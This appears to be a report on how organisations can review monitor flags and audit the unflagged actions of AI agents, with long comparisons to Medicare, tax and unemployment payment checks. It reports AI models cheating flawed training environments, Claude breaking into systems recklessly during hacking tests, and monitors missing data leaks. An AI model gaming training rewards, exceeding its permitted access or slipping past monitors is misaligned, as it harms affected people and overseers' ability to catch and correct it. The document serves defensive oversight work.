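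The 1% figure also matters for deciding when to alert a person. In a session of 1,000 actions, 1% is ten flags, so a rule that sent every session with at least one flag to a reviewer would have caught Mythos 5. But if a monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, a harmless session of the same length would average four flags, and the rule would send nearly every long session to a person.

### People as the slowest stage

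Anthropic's clearest account of having more flags than its reviewers can handle concerns its training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train models. Some have flaws that let a model score well by cheating, which can teach it to misbehave elsewhere. Automated monitors look for these flaws, and a person has to judge each environment they flag.

Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

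Anthropic in effect dealt with the overload by stopping new arrivals, which few organisations could do for a month with their deployed agents. It also changed the default for repaired environments, which now needed new certification before being used in another training run.

Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't report how often this happened or why. Reviewers may have been rushed, had unclear criteria, or come to expect flags to be wrong.

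Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should prevent some mistakes, but each dismissal will probably take longer, so the queue could grow again unless the monitors raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic says it is also working to reduce false alarms with the people who build the environments.

Serious cases also take far more than a few minutes to review. In July, Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. It had still not studied the fourth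 incident in the same depth.

METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. One person working full time would spend 320 hours in that period, enough for 6,400 three-minute reviews. A team that plans its capacity around the average time it takes to review a flag could fall badly behind after a single serious discovery.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

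The July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be compared directly with the rates per action in the earlier examples, because it doesn't reflect how many actions in each run were harmful. If every run contained 1,000 actions, the rate per action would be one in 23.5 million if each harmful run included one harmful action, and one in 47,000 if each included 500.

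Session length also complicates comparisons between sets of records. If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 0.1% of ten-action sessions will contain harm, compared with 9.5% of 1,000-action sessions. An agent used for long tasks could therefore look nearly a hundred times as dangerous per session while behaving no worse at each step. The rate per session is more useful for estimating how many episodes people will have to investigate, while the rate per action is more useful for estimating the precision of a monitor that judges single tool calls.

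The rate of one in 23,500 is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because Claude's task in those tests was to break into something, it ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and the prompt was wrong about the internet connection. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The October cases suggest that milder forms do occur outside hacking exercises, but their frequency can't be determined without a count of sessions.

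The number of known incidents can grow because a developer searches more, even if its agents are not getting worse. Anthropic's public total rose from three break-ins in July to four in September because the company had widened its search, and the additional break-in was the oldest of the four. Judging developers by the number of incidents they disclose would favour those that keep few records or rarely search them.

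Repeating a search with the same blind spots won't reveal the harm it missed. An outside evaluator may have different blind spots, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the search discarded. Ten people could skim 8,000 transcripts in a week, but if one session in 23,500 contained an undiscovered incident, there would be a 71% chance that the sample contained none.

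## Records from payment systems that pay unless a claim is stopped

Governments ran systems that act unless someone flags a problem long before anyone deployed an AI agent. In the United States, traditional Medicare pays hospitals, doctors and suppliers for each service they provide to people who are mostly 65 or older. MedPAC, which advises Congress on the program, reports in *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) that contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion. That is about three million claims a day, at an average of about $390 each.

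Medicare can wrongly pay a claim or wrongly stop one. There are records of both errors, and of similar errors in tax refunds and unemployment benefits.

### A Medicare claim from receipt to payment

A Medicare claim goes first to one of 16 private contractors working for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). For hospital insurance, the statute reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Provisions Relating to the Administration of Part A* requires contractors to pay at least 95% of clean claims within 30 days of receiving them, and to add interest to any they pay late. A claim is clean if it has no defect, lacks no required document and needs no special treatment. The law also bars contractors from paying an electronic claim in the first 13 days, or a paper one in the first 28. Noridian's *Clean Claims*, a contractor's guide for suppliers, calls this minimum wait the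 payment floor and the 30-day limit the payment ceiling.

The payment floor holds every electronic claim for about two weeks, even if nothing looks wrong with it, which gives Medicare time to stop payment. Computers do nearly all the checking in that time. Automated rules, called edits, reject exact duplicates and claims with missing information. Claims for outpatient care, doctors' services and equipment also go through more than 4.5 million coding rules, which catch services that shouldn't be billed together and unlikely quantities, such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails. Other edits compare the diagnosis with Medicare's coverage rules.

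A false claim can pass all of these checks if it is filled out correctly. For example, a supplier breaks no coding rule by billing for an unneeded brace with a real patient's number and the right codes. CMS looks for such suppliers with its Fraud Prevention System, which dates from 2011. *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the system gives risk scores to providers and generally doesn't judge single claims. It looks for patterns such as a sudden jump in billing or a provider whose bills differ sharply from those of its peers.

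A high score can't stop a payment by itself, because CMS has no authority to deny a claim based on data analytics alone. The score becomes a lead for one of five investigation contractors, whose staff may interview patients, visit the provider's premises and read its records. CMS can then require review of all the provider's claims, suspend payments to it or expel it from the program.

In manual prepayment review, clinicians and trained coders read the patient's medical records and decide whether Medicare should cover the service. If the provider doesn't send those records in time, the system denies the claim automatically. Medicare therefore pays a claim by default if nobody questions it, and refuses it by default if the provider doesn't answer a question. These refusals take little of the reviewers' time because the provider has to support the claim. An agent system could borrow the second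 rule by refusing a flagged action until the person who wanted it explains why it is needed. That would shorten the review queue, but it would also create work for many people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

### How few claims a person reads

People review fewer than 1% of Medicare claims, a share that has stayed low for years. In fiscal 2007, contractors reviewed only 0.5% of the 8.7 million home health claims they processed before paying them, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. A newsletter from AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, quotes a GAO count for 2012 of about 1.4 million reviews of all kinds against more than a billion claims, or about one in 700. At that rate, people would review about 140 of the 100,000 daily actions in the running example, fewer than the 960 its two reviewers can manage.

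Reviewing every Medicare claim would cost more than it saved. In 2013 and 2014, according to GAO's *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016), CMS paid an average of $158 for each review by its recovery auditors, who mostly examine claims after payment. At that price, reviewing all 1.2 billion claims from fiscal 2014 would have cost about $190 billion. Medicare's improper payments that year came to nearly $46 billion, so even if reviewers had caught every one, the reviews would have cost about four times what they saved. Simple claims would be cheaper to review than the expensive ones the auditors chose, but the average price would have to fall by about three quarters for universal review to break even.

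CMS gets more claims reviewed without a larger budget by paying recovery auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, generally between 9% and 17.5%. The auditors responded by concentrating on expensive claims. In 2013, 78% of their reviews were of inpatient hospital claims, which accounted for only about 30% of improper payments. They denied many short hospital stays, arguing that the patient could have had the same treatment as an outpatient.

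Hospitals appealed many of those denials, which helped create a large backlog in the appeals system. In 2014, CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed amounts if they withdrew their pending appeals. The additional reviewers had in effect moved the queue to a later stage with less capacity. An organisation that adds model reviewers to an agent monitor could have the same problem if every refusal gives someone a reason to request human review.

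### Savings before and after payment

CMS estimates how much money each type of check saves. The following figures combine categories from CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) and leave out some smaller ones, such as audits of private insurance plans:

| Action | Timing | Estimated savings, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling or deactivating providers | Before later claims | $12,369 million |
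| Finding another insurer that should pay first | Before payment | $6,927 million |
| Automated edits | Before payment | $1,872 million |
| Suspending a provider's payments | Before payment | $563 million |
| Manual reviews and prior authorization of equipment | Before payment | $157 million |
| Recovering money that another insurer owed | After payment | $2,885 million |
| Reviews of paid claims | After payment | $666 million |

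Manual checks of claims before payment account for only 0.6% of the $26.3 billion total. People contribute more than that share, because investigators also read records when they decide whether to expel a provider. An hour spent on that decision can stop thousands of later claims, compared with at most one for an hour spent checking a single claim. Pausing a faulty agent saves reviewers time in the same way.

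The savings from expelling providers are projections of what those providers would otherwise have received, so they are much less certain than recovered money. A single case also dominates them. CMS attributes $9.3 billion of the 2024 total to suppliers suspected of improper billing for urinary catheters, and 98% of that to expulsions. Without that case, total savings would have been about $17 billion.

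In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it withheld more than 99% of the money by suspending payments to the suppliers. That is an impressive result for a system in which people read so few claims, though GAO didn't independently check CMS's savings estimates. The result depended on the two-week hold and on a sudden jump in billing, which is easy to see. A supplier that added a few false claims each week would have been much harder to notice.

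The suspensions stopped only Medicare's payments. Many patients have extra insurance that pays the part of a bill Medicare leaves to them. When CMS suspends a provider, its computers still process the claims and mark them as approved, but CMS holds the money. CMS hadn't told the other insurers about the suspensions, so some of them paid their share. Industry representatives told GAO that private insurers may have lost tens of millions of dollars. CMS began sharing its list of suspended providers in December 2025. A held agent action could cause similar harm if other software had already received a message that the action was complete.

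CMS (2026) reports record Medicare savings of $41.9 billion for fiscal 2025. Avoided costs, through measures such as expulsions and automated denials, made up 68% of the savings, and recoveries only 15%. The one-page announcement doesn't show how much of the 59% increase came from individual large cases, so it is weak evidence that routine screening improved by anything close to that amount.

Recovering money after payment is known as *pay and chase*. A contractor has to find the overpayment, demand the money, track repayments and answer appeals. The health department's inspector general found that between 6% and 9% of the overpayments contractors identified each year from 2007 to 2010 were not collectible. That loss is fairly small, but it excludes overpayments that nobody found.

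Recovery auditors identified $487 million in overpayments in fiscal 2024, and Medicare recovered $382 million. CMS counted $228 million as savings after subtracting refunds to underpaid providers and collections on findings later overturned on appeal. Fierce Healthcare's *Trump admin blocks over $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare lab payments* reported that CMS had identified $1.8 billion in overpayments so far in fiscal 2026 and collected $378 million, or 21%. Some of the rest will be collected later, so the final share should be higher.

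Even with all these checks, CMS estimates from a sample that 6.55% of the money traditional Medicare paid in fiscal 2025, or $28.8 billion, was improper. Missing or insufficient documents account for 68% of the errors, and many of those services may have been justified. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Medicare loses to fraud.

### Concentrating on providers with many errors

Because a contractor can read so few claims, *Targeted Probe and Educate* directs manual review at providers with the highest denial rates or with billing that differs sharply from their peers'. The contractor reads 20 to 40 of a provider's claims, explains the errors in a one-to-one session, and then reads another batch, generally for no more than three rounds. Providers whose data already look compliant aren't selected.

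If a contractor had time to read 120 claims and chose them at random, it would find about 8 with errors at an overall error rate of 7%. If it chose them all from a provider with a 30% error rate, it would find about 36, and training that provider might prevent many more. Reviewers of AI agents could likewise concentrate on the teams or tasks with the most confirmed problems, then correct the instructions or permissions that caused them. However, a small batch can miss a provider's errors. A provider with errors in 10% of its claims has a 12% chance of showing none in a batch of 20.

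Past behaviour is also a poor guide when a provider changes owners. The alleged catheter fraudsters bought supply companies that could already bill Medicare. Similarly, an agent with a long clean record could become dangerous after a model update, or after an attacker gained control of its instructions.

Medicare reviews some new providers more heavily because they have no record to examine. In September 2024, CMS began expanded prepayment review of new hospices in several states where their numbers had grown quickly. By June 2025 it had reviewed 668 of them and expelled 122, or 18%. CMS chose these states because it was worried about them, so new hospices elsewhere may be much less likely to have problems.

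Two trials let providers earn lighter review. Home health agencies and rehabilitation hospitals in selected states first choose whether all their claims are reviewed before submission or after payment. Those that comply for six months can move to spot checks of 5% of claims. MedPAC notes that payments to the rehabilitation hospitals changed by only 4% from 2023 to 2024, and that other changes to the payment system make the home health results hard to interpret. The trials' design is a plausible way to reduce review, but there is little evidence yet about how much it saves.

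### WISeR and the cost of asking first

Medicare uses approve first for a short list of services through *prior authorization*, in which a provider must ask, before treating the patient, whether Medicare will pay. In fiscal 2024, reviewers refused 27.1% of about 176,000 requests for equipment and 20.8% of about 424,000 requests for hospital outpatient services. Payments for braces fell by 85% between 2021 and 2024 as CMS extended the requirement to more types of brace. That fall is much larger than the refusal rate, so many suppliers probably stopped asking. Some of the missing requests would have been wasteful or fraudulent, but payment totals can't show how many patients went without a brace they needed.

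In January 2026, CMS extended prior authorization to more services in six states under a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and CMS pays them a share of the spending they avert. A provider can skip the request and treat the patient first, but the claim must then be reviewed before it is paid.

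The trial has reduced the use of these services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the trial didn't change significantly. The comparison with other states makes this better evidence than a fall in payments alone. The data included patients outside Medicare, which could make the effect on Medicare patients look smaller than it was. The study measured how often people had the procedures, so the fall could include treatment that would have helped.

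Other records suggest that many of the first refusals were wrong. In Texas, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had first been refused. If the physicians were right, more than half of the initial refusals were mistakes. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

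A high refusal rate could be reasonable for services that CMS selected because doctors overuse them, but the payment arrangement gives companies a reason to refuse too much. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal, and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. However, the company doesn't face this loss if the patient gives up without appealing, and EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%.

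The trial also had delays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to answer requests sent through their own websites within 72 hours. In April, Senator Cantwell's office reported figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Approval there used to take one day for urgent cases and three for standard ones, but under WISeR both took 15 to 20 days. Requests sent through Medicare's ordinary contractors can take longer than 72 hours without breaking the rule, so the companies may not have caused all of this delay.

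In the first three months, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients in about 1,000 pages of CMS records. These accounts come largely from critics of the trial, and complaints can't establish how common the problems were. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained in a letter that CMS still hadn't released comprehensive data.

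Putting AI in front of the reviewers therefore didn't remove the shortage of review capacity. When treatment must be approved first, an overloaded reviewer delays all patients, including those whose requests are plainly justified. Under ordinary Medicare rules, the same overload would have let more wasteful treatment through and left most patients unaffected.

### Tax refunds and unemployment benefits

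The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends most tax refunds without anyone examining the return closely. Computer filters hold suspicious refunds, and the IRS may then ask taxpayers to prove their identity or check their income with employers before paying. As with Medicare claims, the law requires interest on late payments, generally after 45 days for refunds.

These filters often stop honest people's refunds. In a report to Congress covering 2018, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, gave false-positive rates of 63% for the identity-theft filters and 81% for the other fraud filters. The IRS defines this rate as the share of held returns that prove legitimate, so precision was 37% and 19%. Both figures are far higher than the 1.8% in the running example, but most people whose refunds were held had still done nothing wrong, and a family that relies on its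 refund to pay rent may not be able to wait.

People whose identities really had been stolen could wait much longer. By 2024, the Advocate reported that the IRS took about 22 months on average to resolve their cases. A person still has to work out which of two returns is genuine, even though a filter can stop a thief's refund in seconds.

Unemployment insurance in 2020 is a clear example of a payment system under sudden overload. As the pandemic closed businesses, new claims across the United States rose within weeks from just over 200,000 a week to about six million. Congress also created a benefit for self-employed people, who at first could certify their own eligibility. The surge of genuine claims made fraudulent ones harder to spot, and the pressure to pay quickly gave states a reason to relax their checks.

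California's State Auditor reported in January 2021 that the state's Employment Development Department had paid about $10.4 billion on claims it later thought might be fraudulent. The department had been slow to strengthen its fraud detection and had removed a safeguard against paying people whose identities it hadn't confirmed. Meanwhile, many people with genuine claims couldn't reach anyone to correct a problem. In the early weeks of the surge, the department's call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls.

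In September 2020 the department took no new claims for two weeks while it installed an identity-checking system and tried to reduce its backlog. Around the end of the year it suspended more than a million existing claims. California's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that more than half of these were legitimate. The department had switched from paying claims it couldn't check to refusing them, but this didn't give it more people to check claims.

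An organisation whose agents suddenly became busier could make the same two mistakes. It might loosen its monitor to keep work moving, discover serious harm some weeks later, and then halt every agent at once. Reviewers would face the largest queue when they had the least time, and many harmless tasks would stop along with the dangerous ones. An unemployment office can't control how quickly people lose their jobs, but a company can usually avoid this problem by slowing its agents early.

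Some checks before payment need hardly any human judgement. The US Treasury's *Do Not Pay* service lets agencies check the people they are about to pay against records of deaths, barred contractors and unpaid federal debts. In March 2025, the president ordered the Treasury to do more of this checking before it releases money on other agencies' behalf. Medicare has also shifted towards acting before payment. In 2025 CMS, which runs Medicare, opened a centre where its experts and law-enforcement officials decide together what to do about suspicious providers, and in February 2026 it stopped enrolling new equipment suppliers for six months.

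A match in a government database still needs care, because death records can list a living person by mistake. A match also doesn't show whether an eligible person has asked for the right amount. Database matching services work best on errors that someone has already recorded, and reviewers still have to handle claims that look suspicious for other reasons.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

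Payment systems can tolerate an error rate that would be alarming for agents. If 6.55% of the 100,000 daily actions in the running example were improper, there would be 6,550 improper actions a day instead of 10. The comparison is loose, because Medicare measures money and counts missing paperwork as an error. Payment systems can tolerate this rate because an average claim is worth only about $390, so an ordinary mistake does little damage, and a provider that stays in the program can repay it out of later claims. An agent's worst action may do more damage than all its other mistakes combined.

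Money paid out isn't always recoverable. GAO describes foreign criminal groups that route payments abroad, and "bust-out" schemes in which fraudsters submit many false claims and try to collect before anyone reacts. CMS responded by running some of its fraud analysis earlier, before it released the money. Similarly, an AI agent's nominally reversible action may need a check beforehand if someone is ready to exploit it immediately.

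Claims also arrive on standard forms with standard codes, which is why Medicare can apply millions of rules to them. Some agent actions are similar, such as a purchase, which has a price and a supplier that software can check against set limits, but a shell command has no fixed set of fields. Experience with payment systems is therefore most useful for agents that issue refunds, place orders or change customer records, and least useful for those that write and run code.

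The 13-day floor has no equivalent in most agent work, since an agent usually needs the result of one step before it can take the next. An organisation could still delay some final steps, for example by holding an agent's outgoing payments overnight or moving deleted files to a folder that empties after two weeks. Such delays do little harm when nobody needs the result immediately. They would also apply to unflagged actions, giving people time to notice what the monitor missed.

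Expelling a provider works because every claim carries a provider identifier and enrolling again takes time and may involve a site visit and fingerprints. An organisation can also revoke an agent's credentials, but someone can start another copy within seconds. If the fault lies in the model or in shared instructions, the new copy will have it too. Reviewers would then need the power to suspend every agent with the same fault, and a quick way to identify them.

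Medicare learns of wrongful refusals partly because someone loses money and complains. Providers and patients can appeal through five levels, and the reversals give CMS some evidence about its reviewers' mistakes. When a monitor blocks an agent, the agent may find another way to do the task or drop that part of it, and the person who asked for the work may never know. An organisation that wants similar evidence would have to record the blocked actions and have someone check some of them later, which takes time from the same reviewers.

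## Audit sampling of the actions nobody flagged

A wrongly blocked action may prompt a complaint, but a harmful action that the monitor lets through can leave no complaint and no flag. In the running example, reviewers find 9 harmful actions among each day's 509 flags. They would see the same flags whether the monitor had missed one other harmful action, a miss rate of 10%, or 90 others, a miss rate of 91%.

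A *random audit* can tell these cases apart. Reviewers take unflagged actions chosen by chance and judge each one as carefully as a flag. If a share *m* of them turn out to be harmful, then

missed harmful actions ≈ *m* × number of unflagged actions

miss rate ≈ missed harmful actions / (missed harmful actions + flagged harmful actions)

If one audited action in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would be missing about 10 harmful actions a day, just over half of the total. This estimate works only if auditors choose actions at random, because complaints and staff reports mostly turn up misses that are easy to notice.

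### How the US government estimates its payment errors

The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires US federal agencies to find out which of their programs make large improper payments, and to estimate the amounts. The White House budget office, OMB, gives the detailed rules in the March 2021 version of Appendix C to its Circular A-123. At least once every three years, an agency must assess each program that spends more than $10 million a year. If the program's improper payments probably exceed either $100 million or both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, the agency must publish a statistically valid estimate each year.

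Appendix C lets the agency and its statistician decide how precise an estimate must be. An estimate counts as valid if it comes with a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the sample. Earlier rules were stricter and required 95% confidence and a margin of three percentage points, according to Econometrica, a consultancy that designed samples under them.

Medicare's estimate comes from its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) program. Each year CMS draws a random sample of claims, asks the providers for the medical records, and checks whether Medicare should have paid. Providers have 45 days to respond but can ask for more time, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. According to CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), reviewers examined 37,651 claims for the 2025 estimate. That is roughly one claim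 in 30,000.

The 6.55% error rate mentioned earlier comes from this sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.9% to 7.2%. The interval helps readers tell real changes from chance. In CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*, the rate rises from 7.38% in 2023 to 7.66% in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to sampling chance. The fall to 6.55% in 2025 is probably too large to be due to chance.

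CERT is too slow for a team that needs to know whether its monitor broke last week. The 2025 rate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, and the health department published it in January 2026. Agent transcripts are available immediately, so auditors could update their estimate every day.

GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports an estimated $186 billion or so in improper payments across the government for fiscal 2025, $24 billion more than the year before. About $153 billion of that was overpayment. The total covers 64 programs and leaves out some that agencies consider risky, including the main cash assistance program for poor families. Inspectors general also found unreliable estimates at seven agencies the previous year.

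A payment is improper if it breaks the program's rules, even if nobody lied, so much of this money isn't fraud. Underpayments count, and so does the right amount paid to the right person without a legally required signature. In CMS's *FY 2025 Medicare Part D Error Rate Findings Results*, which covers the prescription drug benefit, missing or invalid documents account for 75% of the errors in the sample.

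The estimates can also miss fraud. OMB points out that a fraudulent payment looks proper until someone exposes it, and CMS acknowledges that fraud may remain among the claims its CERT reviewers accepted. A provider who forges convincing records could pass review. The improper payment rate can therefore understate fraud even when it overstates the government's losses.

An auditor of agent actions would face both problems, and would often also find that the transcript doesn't show whether the user agreed to an action. Federal agencies have a separate category for payments with missing evidence, the *unknown payment*, which HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, defines as one that an agency can't classify because documents are missing or insufficient. Agent auditors need such a category too, but the cases in it could easily far outnumber the harmful ones. If harm occurs in one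 unflagged action in 100,000 and one audit in 1,000 ends in "can't tell", there will be a hundred unresolved cases for every harmful one.

### How many reviews an estimate needs

For a simple random sample, the number of reviews needed is about

*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected rate of 7.5% and a margin of one percentage point,

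*n* = 1.96² × 0.075 × 0.925 / 0.01² ≈ 2,700

A margin of error of three percentage points would need only about 300 reviews, but a margin of half a point would need nearly 10,700, because halving the margin quadruples the number of reviews needed.

The total number of claims or actions hardly affects the sample size needed unless the sample is a sizable part of that total. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1356*, a copy of a federal rule on surveys of young people who have been in foster care, applies a correction only for groups of up to 5,000. When there is no good guess at *p*, it uses 50%, the value that gives the largest sample.

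CERT reviews about 14 times as many claims as the formula gives for a one-point margin, but its interval is only about a third narrower. One reason is that it measures money, and claims vary widely in value, so a few expensive ones can move the result. CMS also wants separate rates for different kinds of claim, and each kind needs an adequate sample. These rates ranged from 3.15% for most inpatient hospital claims to 24.12% for medical equipment. A company that wanted separate miss rates for emails, payments and shell commands would likewise need a larger audit.

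### When harm is very rare

Error rates of several percent are easy to measure, but the rate in the running example is far lower. Only about one of the 99,491 unflagged actions a day is harmful, so an audit of 2,700 of them would have a 97% chance of finding no harmful actions. The sample-size formula doesn't help in that case, because it would put both the error rate and the margin of error at zero.

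We can still ask how high the rate could be without making an empty result surprising. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, the chance that *n* random reviews all come up clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* clean reviews, auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

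| Clean reviews | Hours at three minutes each | Upper bound on the harmful share | Missed harmful actions a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 1 in 100 | 995 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The rule of three also works for ordinary audits. When an auditor expects no errors in a large set of records and can tolerate an error rate of up to 10%, the rule gives a sample of 30, close to the 29 specified in a federal fuel regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller.

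The audit in the last row of the table would take the example's two reviewers 312 days of working around the clock, with no time for flags. By then the company would probably have changed its agents and its monitor, so the early reviews would describe a system it no longer used.

But if the monitor misses one harmful action a day, 300,000 random reviews should contain about three of them, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. If the auditors find three, their best estimate is one miss a day, but as many as 2.6 a day would still be plausible. After 15,000 hours of work, the company couldn't tell a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions from one that catches 78%.

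Auditors could go faster by reading whole sessions. If a session of 100 actions takes 20 minutes, they cover actions 15 times as quickly. But harmful actions tend to come in groups, so 3,000 clean sessions are weaker evidence than 300,000 clean actions drawn separately. They show only that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contains a harmful action. A second model could also read every unflagged action and send the suspicious ones to people. That might catch many of the harmful actions the first model missed, but nobody would know how many both models had missed.

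### Sampling some actions more heavily

An audit finds more harmful actions if it concentrates on those more likely to be harmful. The auditor sorts actions into groups, called *strata*, and samples some strata more heavily than others. CERT groups services this way, and for a few types of care it also uses a risk score for each provider. It splits hospital outpatient claims into high and low payments to include enough expensive ones in the sample. Auditors can also make each item's chance of selection proportional to its value, a method covered in GAO's *Statistical Sampling*.

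For agents, one stratum might hold actions that scored just below the flag threshold, together with any that could do expensive damage. Suppose these make up 2,000 of the 99,491 unflagged actions a day and contain 80% of the misses. Auditors have time for 440 reviews a day, and spend 200 on this stratum and 240 on everything else. Over 30 days:

| Stratum | Unflagged actions | Harmful | Audited | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
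|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-threshold or costly | 60,000 | 24 | 6,000 | 2.4 | 10 |
| All other | 2,924,730 | 6 | 7,200 | 0.01 | 406 |

If the same 13,200 reviews were spread evenly over all actions, the expected number of finds would be 0.13. Stratifying makes that number about 18 times as large.

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. If an auditor reads one action in ten, each harmful action found counts as ten, because nine similar ones probably went unread. In general, each harmful action found counts as one divided by its chance of selection. Finding two in the first stratum and none in the second would give an estimate of 20 misses a month. Applying the unweighted share of harmful actions in the sample to all unflagged actions would overestimate the misses about 18-fold.

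Raw error counts can be misleading, as the CERT data show. Of the 18,900 sampled billing lines for doctors' and similar services that were not reviewed before payment, 3,779 (20%) contained errors. CMS estimates that only 8.44% of the money for such services was improper. The 20% is a share of lines, not dollars, and comes from a sample that deliberately overrepresents some services.

Stratifying does much less to rule out harm in the larger group. If all 7,200 reviews there come up clean, by the rule of three there could still be up to one harmful action in 2,400, or about 41 a day. Limiting what those actions can do may help more than auditing them. If a sandbox kept the damage from each one below $5, 41 a day would cost at most about $200.

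A biased risk score makes this weakness worse. Suppose the monitor always gives low scores to emails that leak customer data, and all 30 of the month's misses are such leaks. They all fall into the larger stratum, where the audit has a 93% chance of finding none, which would give an estimate of zero misses. In the remaining months, auditors would usually find one leak and report 406 misses. The weighted estimate would be badly wrong every month, even though it is right on average because every action has some chance of selection.

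Auditors can reduce this risk by defining some strata without the score, for example by type of tool, team, or whether an agent has recently been updated. They also shouldn't see the score while judging an action, since a low one could persuade them that nothing is wrong. Every group must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for groups that auditors never sample.

### Testing the auditors

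All these estimates assume that auditors recognise harm when they read it. If they recognise only half, the real number of misses is twice the estimate, and bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 clean reviews. They may recognise less than half, because players of the airport-screening game described earlier missed most of the rarest items, and harm among unflagged actions is far rarer.

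Planting known bad items, as in the seeded tests described earlier, shows how much auditors catch. Software on some airport X-ray machines routinely adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Investigators can also test the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The screeners' true catch rate for such items was plausibly between about 1% and 12%, so 70 tests were enough to show a serious problem.

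Seeded tests take little time because the tester decides how many bad items there are. If auditors catch about 75% of harmful actions, the sample-size formula gives 72 seeded items for a margin of 10 percentage points. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes under four hours, compared with 15,000 hours to bound the monitor's misses. The company can then divide its audit estimate of the number of misses by the auditors' catch rate.

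The tests also change the catch rate they measure. Ten seeded items among 960 reviews make harm appear about 1% of the time, and people catch a larger share of harmful items when those items are more common. The measured catch rate may therefore fall if the seeding stops. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded items, particularly if one person writes them all in the same style. The test software must also prevent a seeded action from running if a reviewer approves it.

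The biggest limitation of seeded tests is that they only cover failures someone has already thought of. Suppose half of real harmful actions resemble the seeded ones, and auditors catch 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. They would score 80% on the test but catch only 50% of real harmful actions. Tests of monitors have the same limitation. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, missed a much larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks. Random audits can find failures nobody has imagined, if the auditor recognises them as harmful.

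### Dividing time between flags and audits

In the running example, the two reviewers can do 960 reviews a day, and flagged actions take up 509 of those. Flagged actions should come first because, with the costs used earlier, reviewing one prevents about $160 of harm on average, while reviewing a random unflagged action prevents about 9 cents of harm, and only if someone can still undo the action. The reason to audit unflagged actions is to learn whether the monitor works.

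Audits have no veto window, so reviewers can do them when the queue is empty and put them aside when a flag arrives, without making flags wait longer. The 451 spare reviews a day would cover the 440 audits in the stratified example and 10 seeded tests, though a real team should do fewer so that its reviewers can rest. Ten seeded tests a day would total 300 in a month, enough to measure a 75% catch rate to within about five percentage points.

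The general audits are most useful for detecting a large failure. Suppose a software update makes one in 1,000 of the supposedly low-risk actions harmful, or about 97 a day. At 240 audits a day, an auditor who recognises the harm would find the first case after about four days on average. At 48 a day, it would take about three weeks. If each harmful action costs $10,000, the extra delay would cost more than $16 million.

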